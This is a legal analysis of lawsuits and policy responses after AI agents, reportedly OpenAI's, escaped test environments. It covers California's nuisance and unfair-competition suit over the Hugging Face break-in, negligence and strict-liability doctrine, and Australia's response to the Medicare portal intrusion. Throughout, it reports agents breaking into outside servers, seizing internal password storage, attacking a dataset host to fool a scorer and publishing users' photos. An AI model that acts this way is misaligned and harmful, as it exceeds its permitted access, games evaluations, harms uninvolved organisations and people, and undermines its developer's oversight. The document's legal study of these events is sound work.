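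According to the state, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI had told the public about only 27 such incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). These totals don't show how serious the incidents were. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives examples including an attack on RubyGems, a public store of software packages, and the taking of data from Australian government websites. In another case, agents gained control of OpenAI's password storage system. Nobody alleges that OpenAI permanently lost control of an agent.

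The Unfair Competition Law, which LASST also invokes, covers unfair and fraudulent business practices as well as unlawful ones. Bonta says OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) also reports an allegation that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring required by its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A public prosecutor, unlike LASST, can bring such a claim without showing a loss of money or property.

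California is asking the court to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices, end the nuisance, repay improperly obtained money, give up any profits from the violations, and pay civil penalties. The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its operating company. If each loss of control were one violation, 80 of them would cost $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Courts can instead count misleading statements, of which there may be far more. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

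OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and to its stronger safeguards. The case is at its opening stage, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

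### Suing when the victim does not

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. Blocking a highway and polluting a river are traditional examples. In California the interference must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people, though not necessarily equally. Private claimants can sue only if the nuisance has specially injured them, but a public official can sue on the public's behalf and ask the court to abate, or end, the nuisance.

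This is useful when the direct victim does not sue, and Hugging Face so far has not. A company may have good commercial reasons not to sue a frontier developer, and OpenAI was one of Hugging Face's customers. The attorney general could also investigate before suing. Bonta served a subpoena in September, but *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI returned little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

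The nuisance claim is probably weakest on the requirement of a public right. Breaking into one company's servers is a private wrong, and 80 such wrongs don't obviously amount to interference with a public right. Bonta replies that OpenAI's testing threatens any computer connected to the internet and that the public should not have to pay for protection against it. He describes the risk fairly, but his argument could also make any company that sells insecure software liable for nuisance. OpenAI can also argue that the interference was not substantial, since Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets.

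Courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends. In 2017 a California appeal court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it would not extend public nuisance to the sale of lawful products. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) let most school districts' nuisance claims against social media companies proceed, but not those under the law of Illinois, New Jersey, Rhode Island or South Carolina. Bonta has one advantage over the claimants in all these cases, because OpenAI was running the agents on its own computers, whereas manufacturers no longer controlled the paint and pills when they did harm.

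To be liable, the paint companies had to know that lead paint was a hazard, but not which children it would poison. By the same reasoning, Bonta would have to show that OpenAI knew its tests were hazardous, which is much easier than showing that it knew about the break-in. A nuisance can also result from carelessness or from an abnormally dangerous activity. Negligence and strict liability therefore matter here even though California's suit is not an ordinary claim for damages. Florida's June 2026 suit over ChatGPT pleads both directly, alongside public nuisance (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026).

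### Did OpenAI have to foresee this escape?

In a California negligence case, foreseeability comes up at three stages, and the court describes the danger in more detail at some than at others.

To decide whether there was a duty of care, the judge asks whether a general category of conduct is likely enough to cause a general kind of harm. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), a lorry driver had stopped beside a motorway for a snack, and another driver veered off the road and died in a collision with the lorry. The state supreme court held that the lorry driver owed a duty of care because stopping beside a fast road can foreseeably cause collisions. In OpenAI's case, the category might be testing hacking agents in an environment with some route to the internet, and the harm might be intrusion into strangers' computers. OpenAI would not have had to foresee that the agents would target Hugging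 Face.

At the next stage, the jury decides whether the defendant was careless, and the details matter more. It would ask what a reasonable developer who had seen everything OpenAI's staff had seen would have expected when the company restarted the tests on 7 July.

Finally, the harm must result from the danger that made the conduct careless. If OpenAI was careless because agents might escape and attack someone, an attack on Hugging Face plainly qualifies. OpenAI would have a better argument that the harm fell outside that danger if an escaped agent had posted a false rumour that caused a run on a bank.

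Courts do not usually excuse a defendant because a foreseeable kind of harm came about in a bizarre way. OpenAI's lawyers would still describe the event as narrowly as possible. They might argue that nobody could have expected hundreds of agents to attack a dataset host to fool a scorer that wasn't checking for cheating.

### Earlier incidents and published tests

OpenAI's earlier incidents are the best evidence that this one was foreseeable. Its agents had reached the internet in May and had seized control of an internal service by 5 July. The total of more than 80 incidents is less helpful until the state can show when each one happened and when OpenAI learned of it. An escape that OpenAI discovered only in September does not show what its staff should have expected in July, unless competent monitoring would have revealed it sooner.

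California courts also require stronger evidence of foreseeability when the precaution is more burdensome. In *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993), the state supreme court held that a shopping centre need not hire security guards unless violent crime is highly foreseeable, which usually requires evidence of similar earlier crimes. That case concerned landowners and criminals, but a judge could apply similar reasoning to AI. The alarm of 27 June may have been enough to require OpenAI to search thoroughly for escaped agents, but not enough to require it to halt its whole testing programme.

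Published safety tests can put other developers on notice too. If a report shows that a model can escape from one kind of isolated environment, a developer that keeps using that kind of environment will find it hard to argue that its own model's escape was unforeseeable. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model under test had tried to breach the institute's systems to find answers to an impossible task. OpenAI's agents behaved similarly, but the institute published its report after the Hugging Face break-in, so the report will be more useful in a lawsuit over a later escape.

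Broad warnings are much weaker evidence than test results. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits, quotes years of alarming statements by AI executives, including Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. A jury could conclude from the remark that Altman took the danger seriously, but it couldn't work out how closely OpenAI should have watched a hacking test.

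Jurors may find foreseeability less difficult than lawyers do. Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* warns companies that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards. People also tend to overestimate how predictable an accident was once they know it happened. This helps claimants, but it may also make a developer liable for an accident it could not have foreseen.

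### The Hand formula

Foreseeing a risk does not oblige anyone to remove it at any price. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge in New York harbour broke loose and sank while the attendant who should have been aboard had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss it would cause, *L*. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

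*B* < *PL*.

Suppose a developer could isolate its test computers for $2 million, and without isolation there is a 5 per cent chance of a $100 million loss. The expected loss is $5 million, so if isolation would eliminate the risk, a developer that doesn't isolate the computers is negligent. If isolation would only lower the chance from 5 to 4 per cent, it would prevent an expected loss of $1 million, and the developer may reasonably do without it. For an imperfect precaution, *P* therefore has to mean the reduction in probability, which in this example must be more than two percentage points to justify the cost.

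Judges rarely ask juries to do this arithmetic, and the formula is mostly a summary of how lawyers argue about reasonable care.

For many frontier risks, neither the probability of harm nor the size of the loss is known. One expert might put the chance of an escape at 0.1 per cent and the loss at $1 million, for an expected loss of $1,000. Another might say 10 per cent and $10 billion, for an expected loss of $1 billion. Every precaution a developer might consider costs something in between. Because the claimant has to prove negligence, a jury that cannot choose between the experts should find for the developer.

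This problem is smaller when a precaution is cheap. If a second team could review an alarm for $20,000 of staff time, the review would be worth doing against a $100 million loss even if it reduced the chance of that loss by only one in 5,000. So even without a good estimate of the risk, it seems that OpenAI should probably have looked harder at the alarm in June. Its alleged failure to follow its own monitoring policy also reduces the need for an estimate, because a company's internal rules are evidence of what it considered worthwhile and affordable, though they don't set the legal standard.

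By contrast, a pause in testing that costs $300 million is never worthwhile if the largest possible loss is $100 million. If an escape could do $100 billion of damage, the same pause is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of an escape by more than 0.3 percentage points. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on how bad people think an escape could be, and the few incidents so far provide little evidence about that. Although negligence law is well suited to punishing a company that ignored an alarm, it is a poor way to decide whether a company should train a more capable model at all.

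### When every developer takes the same risk

Pusateri's reply that every major lab faces this challenge sounds like an appeal to industry custom. The leading case on custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which Hand also wrote. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank the barges off New Jersey. With a working radio, the crews would have been warned in time to shelter, but few tug owners supplied one. Hand still held the owners liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting an available device.

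OpenAI therefore can't defend itself merely by showing that Anthropic, Google and Meta had similar accidents. Those accidents might even hurt its defense if one of those companies was using an affordable safeguard that would have contained OpenAI's agents.

But the tug owners' failure was easy to identify, because radios were cheap and weather reports were already on the air. If no known method reliably contains frontier agents, a claimant cannot point to a similar precaution that the developer failed to take. The nonprofits suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX allege that the companies have no reliable method of controlling their systems, and that "Defendants must be stopped." Suing all five answers the objection that the law is singling one of them out. Yet the allegation would be awkward in a negligence case, because the only precaution left is to stop, and judges are reluctant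 to declare an industry's central activity careless.

Competition makes the problem worse because a developer that delays a model for more safety testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. Industry practice can then settle at a level of risk that none of the companies would have chosen alone. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court could require all of them to take more care, but it would have to do so in a lawsuit about one accident, with little evidence about the other companies.

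### Purely financial loss

Even a careless developer may owe little in negligence, because courts generally do not compensate strangers for purely financial loss. California's supreme court applied this rule in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A leak from an underground gas storage facility near Los Angeles had driven thousands of households from their homes for months, and local businesses sued over lost customers. Their losses were easy to foresee, but the court rejected the negligence claims because it found no sensible way to separate businesses near the leak from their suppliers and everyone who dealt with them.

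Courts make exceptions for special relationships. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), for example, a restaurant could sue a builder whose delays had kept it closed, although the builder's contract was with the landlord. A company that an escaped agent happens to attack has no such relationship with the developer.

If agents escape and wreck a company's machines, the company can recover for the property damage. Courts are divided on whether deleted or corrupted data also counts as property damage. The cost of investigating a break-in that damaged nothing looks like a financial loss instead, as do the sales that other businesses lose while a service they rely on is offline.

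The rule also weakens the developer's reason to be careful. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that escaped agents will destroy $3 million of equipment at a hosting company and cost its customers $50 million in sales. The expected loss is $2.65 million, so a $2 million precaution that prevents it is worthwhile. But the developer would have to pay only for the equipment, an expected $150,000, so it would be much cheaper to skip the precaution. Many software failures do most of their damage through financial losses like these lost sales, so the rule leaves a large gap in negligence law even when nobody disputes that the developer was at fault.

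California's suit largely avoids the gap because abatement orders and civil penalties are not damages for negligence. Similarly, after the gas leak, the businesses lost their negligence claims, but the gas company had already agreed to pay $119.5 million to settle lawsuits by the state, the county and the city of Los Angeles. Such a settlement can make a company more careful without compensating everyone who lost money.

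### The argument for strict liability

Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care in using AI agents cannot eliminate the risk to others. Courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite, which can send a rock through a neighbour's roof despite every precaution.

Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, wants courts to put advanced AI in this category. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) notes that developers themselves say their models are quickly getting better at hacking and that safeguards will always be imperfect. If so, some risk remains however careful the developer is. Porcaro argues that under strict liability, juries would no longer have to decipher cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care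 required, and developers would have a financial reason to invent better safeguards. Porcaro would also let a victim recover the full loss from either the company hosting the model or the person using it.

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who compared OpenAI's agents to employees, has made a related argument since 2024. Weil would treat training and deploying powerful, unpredictable systems as abnormally dangerous, because a claimant can rarely name a precaution that would have solved the alignment problem. *The T.J. Hooper* leaves claimants with this difficulty when everyone can see the danger but nobody can identify a missing precaution like the radio in that case. Weil would add punitive damages for risks too large to insure.

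Porcaro concedes the argument isn't a "slam-dunk", because courts have traditionally identified these activities by their risk of physical harm. The American Law Institute's current summary requires a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it excludes common activities. The agents at Hugging Face took data and passwords but injured nobody. Porcaro thinks courts could extend the doctrine, especially where a cyberattack leads to physical harm, as it might if an agent shut down a hospital's equipment. An extension limited to those cases would still leave out most of the incidents so far.

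The exclusion of common activities is easier to overcome. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but very few organisations run thousands of hacking agents with their safeguards off. A court could limit strict liability to that kind of testing, and would be more likely to accept such a rule than one covering all advanced AI.

### The case against it

Strict liability may be unnecessary if ordinary care would have prevented the accident. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway car near Chicago, and the clean-up cost about $1 million. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the manufacturer that shipped the chemical strictly liable. He reasoned that careful maintenance and inspection could prevent such leaks, and that negligence law already gave people a reason to take that care.

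The same objection applies to the Hugging Face case. Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, missed warning signs and lacked proper oversight. The more convincing those allegations are, the less California needs strict liability. But if OpenAI defends itself by proving that every careful lab has escapes, it strengthens the argument that testing these systems is abnormally dangerous. Claimants can plead both negligence and strict liability, as Florida has, and see which one the evidence supports.

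Strict liability could also discourage useful research. A strictly liable developer pays for all the harm its research does to others but captures only part of the benefit, since competitors and the public also gain from what it learns. It might therefore forgo research whose total benefits exceed its total costs. Testing is especially vulnerable. OpenAI was running its agents to measure how dangerous they were, and a rule that covered tests but not released models would give developers a reason to test less and discover dangers later. Applying strict liability to both would remove that incentive but revive the dispute about common use.

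These objections are strongest against a broad rule and weaker where a developer has followed every known precaution but its agents still escape and damage someone's property. Negligence law would leave the victim to pay for damage from an experiment it had no part in and gained nothing from, though the developer could much more easily insure against the loss or run the test another way.

Porcaro suggests that state legislatures could act if courts don't. A statute could extend strict liability to data loss and the cost of responding to a break-in, which judges probably won't do on their own. A statute covering any software that can cause serious harm despite reasonable care would stay technology-neutral, but it might also make an ordinary hosting company liable for an unavoidable failure. If the statute instead named the testing of frontier systems, developers would know whether it applied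 to them, but it would no longer be neutral.

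## Australia's reliance on existing law and the Medicare portal breach

The lawsuits over Hugging Face apply general law to an accident that its drafters never considered. Australia's government chose to rely on general law before anything had gone wrong, announcing in December 2025 that existing law would remain its main protection against AI risks. Six months later, an OpenAI agent broke into one of the government's websites. No other country has tested this approach so directly, although a single break-in that did little damage is a limited test.

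### Dropping the mandatory guardrails

In September 2024 Australia's industry department proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. Organisations would have had to manage risks, test their systems, keep records and give people a way to challenge the systems' decisions. The proposal also covered highly capable general-purpose models, because nobody can foresee all their uses.

Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped the guardrails. Its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, relies instead on "strong existing, largely technology-neutral legal frameworks". It lists consumer protection, product liability, competition, workplace, privacy, copyright and online safety law, and medical device rules. The Treasury had already reviewed consumer law and found that people who buy AI products have the same protections as people who buy anything else, though some minor points needed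 clarifying.

Under the plan, existing regulators would each deal with AI in their own field. A new AI Safety Institute would test models, advise the regulators and collect their reports of gaps in the law. The government argued that this approach was flexible and practical and used regulators' existing expertise. It also wanted to give businesses the confidence to adopt AI. It treated existing law as enough for now, with targeted changes where regulators found a problem, but it did not rule out new laws and promised that it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation was needed.

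Most of the laws in the plan concern AI sold or used in Australia. A company testing an unreleased model in another country isn't selling it to Australian customers or using it on Australian patients or employees, so few of these laws would give an Australian regulator a reason to look at the test.

### Supporters and critics of the plan

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, had set out the economic case in an interim report in August 2025. It wanted regulators to look for gaps in existing law first and fill them with technology-neutral rules where possible, using AI-specific rules only as a last resort. It also wanted the government to pause the mandatory guardrails until these reviews were finished. The commission estimated that AI could add about A$116 billion to the economy over ten years and warned that poorly designed regulation would put some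 of this at risk. Its argument resembles ICLE's about the option value of waiting, and both depend on the first failures being small.

In January 2024 the government had itself reported that existing laws probably did too little to prevent harm from AI before it occurred. That November, a Senate committee recommended a dedicated law for high-risk AI, with general-purpose models explicitly included in the list of high-risk uses. The government did not reply until April 2026, two months before the agent broke into the Medicare portal. *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) repeated that established laws would "remain the foundation".

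In 2025 Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that campaigns for AI safety legislation, tried to test the government's position by asking experts whether Australia's existing measures could deal with several threats from general-purpose AI, including unreliable agents, access to dangerous capabilities and loss of control. Large majorities judged the measures inadequate. The survey is better evidence of what experts worry about than of what the law covers, because an expert on AI may know little about criminal law and people who fear a threat are more likely to answer questions about it. However, the threat from unreliable agents materialised within a year.

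### What the agent did

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's universal health insurance scheme, Medicare, publishes aggregate figures for researchers through a separate statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the break-in from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, OpenAI had an agent researching medical spending. The agent ran inside the company without the safeguards typical of public models. It first tried to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and failed. It then tried the Medicare portal and found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without an account or password. The agent read parts of the portal's internal program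 files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, other personal information or login credentials, deleted anything, or left itself a way back in. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) reports that the government also found no evidence that patient records had been accessed. Still, the ability to write files to a server is a high level of access, and a criminal who found the same flaw could have put it to worse use.

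This was a clear example of agentic misbehaviour, though a less dramatic loss of control than the one at Hugging Face, where agents escaped from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. In the *Terms of Reference* for its review of the incident, the prime minister's department (PM&C) describes the agent's work as an "internet research task". OpenAI had apparently let the agent go online for an innocent purpose, and the agent broke into a website when the public pages did not have what it was looking for.

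### How long it took to tell the government

OpenAI discovered the break-in around 11 August, during a review of billions of earlier agent runs, and notified Services Australia on 10 September. Stone counts 54 days from the break-in to its discovery and another 30 before the notification.

The notice was an email about a "security vulnerability", sent at 2.42 a.m. to an address where the public can report security flaws. Nobody at Services Australia saw it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute did not hear about the incident until nine days after the email arrived. The government was therefore responsible for part of the delay, though much less of it than OpenAI. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, told the public on 24 September.

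No Australian law appears to have required OpenAI to report the breach sooner. Australia's laws on reporting cyber incidents generally put the duty on the victim. The operator of a critical power station or hospital, for example, must report a serious attack on its own systems within 12 hours. Privacy law similarly requires the organisation that holds the information to report breaches. These rules make sense when the intruder is a criminal, who can't be expected to report the intrusion. They work badly when the intruder belongs to a large company that knows what happened and the victim has not noticed anything.

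### Why a prosecution was doubtful

The obvious offence is unauthorised access to restricted data, under section 478.1 of the Commonwealth Criminal Code, Australia's main federal criminal statute. Restricted data is data protected by an access control system. That probably includes the portal's internal program files, though not its published statistics.

In some ways the offence suits this case better than the American hacking statutes do. A person "causes" access under the Code if their conduct substantially contributes to it, so a prosecutor doesn't have to argue about whether the agent or its developer entered the server. The offence also covers conduct abroad that has a result in Australia. If all the conduct took place overseas and the defendant is foreign, the attorney-general must consent to the prosecution.

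The prosecutor must then prove that the defendant intended to cause the access and knew that it was unauthorised. Under the Code, people intend a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Awareness that it *might* happen is only recklessness, which is not enough for this offence.

A company has no mind of its own, so Part 2.5 of the Code sets out when a court can attribute intention or knowledge to it. A prosecutor has four main ways to show that a company authorised or permitted an offence:

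- The board of directors carried out the conduct, or authorised or permitted it.
- A senior manager did so, unless the company proves that it took proper care to prevent it.
- The company had a culture that directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to breaches of the law in question.
- The company failed to create and maintain a culture that required people to obey that law.

The first two depend on what particular people intended or knew. If directors or managers were only reckless, the Code expressly prevents a prosecutor from using that recklessness to prove intention. Nothing public suggests that anyone senior at OpenAI knew in June that the agent would break into a government website.

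The rules on corporate culture are more promising because they don't require a guilty director. If investigators found messages showing that OpenAI's researchers often saw agents enter other people's systems and treated it as a normal part of the work, a court might attribute intention to the company. But the public evidence suggests poor supervision more than tolerance of crime. OpenAI may have sincerely forbidden hacking even though it took 54 days to notice that its own agent had done it.

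The Code's wording is also a problem. It attributes intention to a company that permitted "the commission of the offence", which seems to assume that somebody committed one. OpenAI could argue that no human had the required intention, so there was no offence for its culture to permit. A prosecutor could reply that the culture rules exist for cases where no individual is guilty. Prosecutors have rarely used these rules, so there is little case law to settle the argument.

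The Code also contains a rule on corporate negligence that fits the incident quite well, but it applies only to offences for which negligence is enough, and unauthorised access is not one of them. Under this rule, a court can consider the conduct of many employees together and find evidence of negligence in inadequate supervision or poor systems for passing on information. Even where the rule applies, criminal negligence is harder to prove than civil negligence, because the defendant must have fallen so far short of reasonable care that the conduct deserves punishment.

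In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), lawyer Blaine Hattie would not say whether anyone had committed an offence but called AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind". Hattie expected prosecutors to have great difficulty proving the operator's fault when an agent had acted in ways the operator neither directed nor foresaw.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, disagreed, telling the same magazine that Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company". Walsh thought OpenAI could easily have prevented the break-in, for example by disconnecting the agent's computer from the internet. An agent doing internet research needs web pages, though OpenAI could perhaps have given it saved copies. Walsh's complaint is mostly about carelessness, and a court could accept all of it and still acquit OpenAI of intentional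 access.

Dana McKay, a computing academic at RMIT University, made a point that would help a prosecutor more. She called the word "misaligned" a bit disingenuous because developers program their models to overcome obstacles. A company that trains agents to persist has some idea of what they may do when a website refuses their request. But McKay's point does not establish intention, because prosecutors would have to show that OpenAI was aware that this agent would break in, or perhaps that some agent would.

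Even a conviction would have cost OpenAI very little. The maximum sentence for an individual is two years in prison, which under the usual federal formula becomes a fine of about A$200,000 for a company. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

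### Could the government have sued?

Civil law does not require intention, but it would not have given the government an easy claim either. The Australian Consumer Law counts computer software as goods, whereas American courts are still debating the question. But its strict liability for defective goods applies only when a business has supplied them, and OpenAI had not supplied this agent to anyone. It also compensates mainly for personal injury and damage to household property, so it would not cover the cost of investigating a break-in to a government server.

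A negligence claim is a little more promising in Australia than in California, because Australian courts sometimes award damages to strangers for purely financial loss. In *Perre v Apand* (1999), the High Court found a company liable to potato growers after it supplied diseased seed to a neighbouring farm. The disease never reached the growers' own crops, but Western Australia banned imports of potatoes grown near an outbreak. The growers won partly because they were a small group the company could have identified in advance, and because they could do nothing to protect themselves.

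A government agency could argue that it was equally unable to supervise OpenAI's research. OpenAI would answer that its agent might have visited almost any website, so the possible victims were not an identifiable group. It could also point out that Services Australia controlled its own server and had left a flaw in it. The break-in did so little damage that the claim would hardly have been worth the cost of a trial.

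### What the government has decided

The prime minister's department and several security agencies reviewed the incident. The terms of reference covered whether existing offences, liabilities and penalties were "sufficient and effective", a question the government had already largely answered in its National AI Plan. On 10 November the government released 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It did not publish the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

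By then the government was already moving away from the plan. In July, two months before OpenAI's email, it had announced an Office of AI and a set of Australian Standards for AI. *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules* (Gupta, 2026) describes commitments to creative workers and clear rules for data centres. *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (SBS News, 2026) lists copyright, education, the workforce and energy among the concerns the framework was to address. So the breach probably explains the new emphasis on frontier safety better than it explains the decision to legislate.

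Many of the measures that Australia discussed in November are still only ideas, and none of them is in force:

| Measure | Position after the announcement |
|---|---|
| A regulator that can enforce significant penalties | Announced; the government plans legislation for 2027 |
| Security controls throughout a model's development and use | Announced as a duty for frontier developers |
| Independent evaluation of models | Announced as a duty for frontier developers |
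| Rapid notification of incidents | Announced as a duty, though the review itself only asked the government to consider one |
| Legal protection for those who report incidents or near misses | Officials will explore options |
| Criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation | Officials will consider options |
| A "failure to prevent" offence | Officials will consider options |

The difference matters most for incident reporting. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that Albanese promised mandatory notification as part of the new standards. The corresponding recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", so accepting it commits the government only to considering such reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia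 Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no reporting duty and sets no start date.

A reporting deadline would have helped only partly in the Medicare case. If OpenAI had been required to report the break-in within three days of discovering it, the government would have known in mid-August, about four weeks sooner. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before the discovery. Only better monitoring could have done that, which is presumably one purpose of the planned duty to keep security controls in place during development.

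A deadline may also discourage developers from looking closely at their old records, since they cannot report what they have not found. OpenAI discovered this incident only because it searched its old records. The recommendation on legal protection might reduce that problem. It is modelled on Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict what agencies can do with information that a company gives them about a cyber incident. But with too much protection, regulators could lose some of the evidence they need to punish a careless developer.

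### The "failure to prevent" offence

The possible new offence would cover a developer whose model causes harm, if the developer "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". It would largely remove the difficulty Hattie described, because a prosecutor could focus on the company's precautions. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, explained the aim by saying there should never be an argument "that someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

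Australia already has an offence of this type for bribery. Since September 2024 a company has been liable if an employee, contractor or other associate bribes a foreign official for the company's benefit, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The prosecution doesn't have to show that the directors knew. The AI proposal is based on the same idea but seems to treat the failure to take reasonable steps as part of the offence. If so, the prosecution would have to prove that failure, probably with evidence held by a developer overseas.

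Bribery also has a settled definition, whereas "harmful conduct" by a model could be read in many ways. The Medicare agent took no personal information and broke nothing, and Albanese called the direct implications of the incident minor, so OpenAI could argue that there was no harm to prevent. Parliament could avoid this argument by listing the kinds of conduct that count as harmful, starting with unauthorised access to a computer.

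### Replacing general law or repairing it

Within a year of publishing the National AI Plan, the Australian government decided that frontier developers needed their own law and regulator. This is fairly strong evidence against the ambitious version of the claim, since the government had strong political reasons to defend its plan. But the decision was a political judgement, and no Australian court has ruled on whether OpenAI committed an offence. Prosecutors have also never tried to use the rules on corporate culture against a developer.

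The breach also does not show that the government was wrong to drop the guardrails. They would probably not have been in force by June 2026, and it is doubtful that they would have applied to an American company's internal test of an unreleased model. A defender of the plan could add that waiting worked more or less as the Productivity Commission had hoped, because the first failure did little harm and revealed gaps that the government is now filling.

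Australia could fill some of those gaps with laws that don't mention AI. Parliament could create an offence of negligently causing unauthorised access to a computer, and the Code's existing rule on negligent companies would then apply. Parliament could also require any organisation that discovers its software in someone else's system to tell that system's owner promptly. That duty would cover a badly written web crawler as well as a frontier agent, and it would have obliged OpenAI to send its email in August. Dickinson, who wants legal change to be rare, modest and general, could support both changes.

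Independent evaluation of models is much harder to require in technology-neutral terms. A law requiring outside experts to examine all software capable of breaking into a computer would cover thousands of ordinary security tools, and one covering all software would be absurd. Parliament has to say which systems are dangerous enough to need an evaluation, and any useful definition will probably refer to AI. It also needs people who can do the evaluations. The government has given that job to the AI Safety Institute, and the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked how anyone will know that the evaluators can do it.

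Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the new standards would apply to all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. The government can pressure OpenAI because OpenAI wants Australian customers. It would have much less influence over a developer with no business in the country, although that developer's agents could reach the same websites.

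## Privacy law when an AI agent opens personal records

Some of the people affected by OpenAI's escaped agents may never have used its products. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that by early October 2026 the company had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its agents and was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data. According to Stanciuc, California alleges that some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. No court has tested this allegation, and the state is not suing under a privacy statute. Privacy law still looks promising for the employees because much of it applies whether or not anyone meant to break in.

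### Controllers and the duty to secure data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, places most of its duties on the "controller", the person or organisation that, alone or with others, decides the purposes and means of processing personal data. A "processor" handles data on a controller's behalf. For example, an employer is the controller of its payroll records, and the company that runs its payroll software is a processor. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, and processing includes collecting, reading and storing it.

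Controllers and processors must take security measures appropriate to the risk, but a successful break-in does not prove that they failed to. After hackers took data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that the agency could still defend its measures as appropriate, but had the burden of proving it. The court also held that a person's fear that their data will be misused can count as damage. An organisation that an AI agent breaks into may therefore be sued, even though it is itself a victim.

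Regulators may also come to expect more of such organisations. In September 2026 the Spanish data protection agency, the AEPD, announced its first notification of a personal data breach carried out with an AI agent. Constantin (2026) reports in *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* that the agent logged in to an organisation's application, searched it for flaws, and was then able to alter personal data and open invoices. Francisco Pérez Bes of the AEPD wrote that risk analyses should now explicitly cover AI attacks, and that procedures designed for manual attacks may be too slow. He added that the use of a model in an attack does not mean its provider built it for malicious use. The intruder in this case was a third party using the agent, not the provider.

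### When an agent publishes its own user's pictures

The GDPR is easiest to apply when an agent misuses data that its developer already holds. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images online in 53 cases. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) reports that these users had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data, and that the images had passed through a filter meant to disconnect them from their owners. OpenAI said the agents had shared the images through links that were not publicly accessible, and that most of the images were now offline. It did not say whether the images showed real people.

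If the images showed recognisable Europeans, OpenAI would have few defences under the GDPR. It decided to collect the images and what to use them for, so it was the controller and had to protect them from its own agents as well as from outside hackers. A filter that removes the owner's name does not make a face anonymous, and agreeing to training does not mean agreeing to publication. The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes accidental disclosure, so nobody has to establish what the agent intended.

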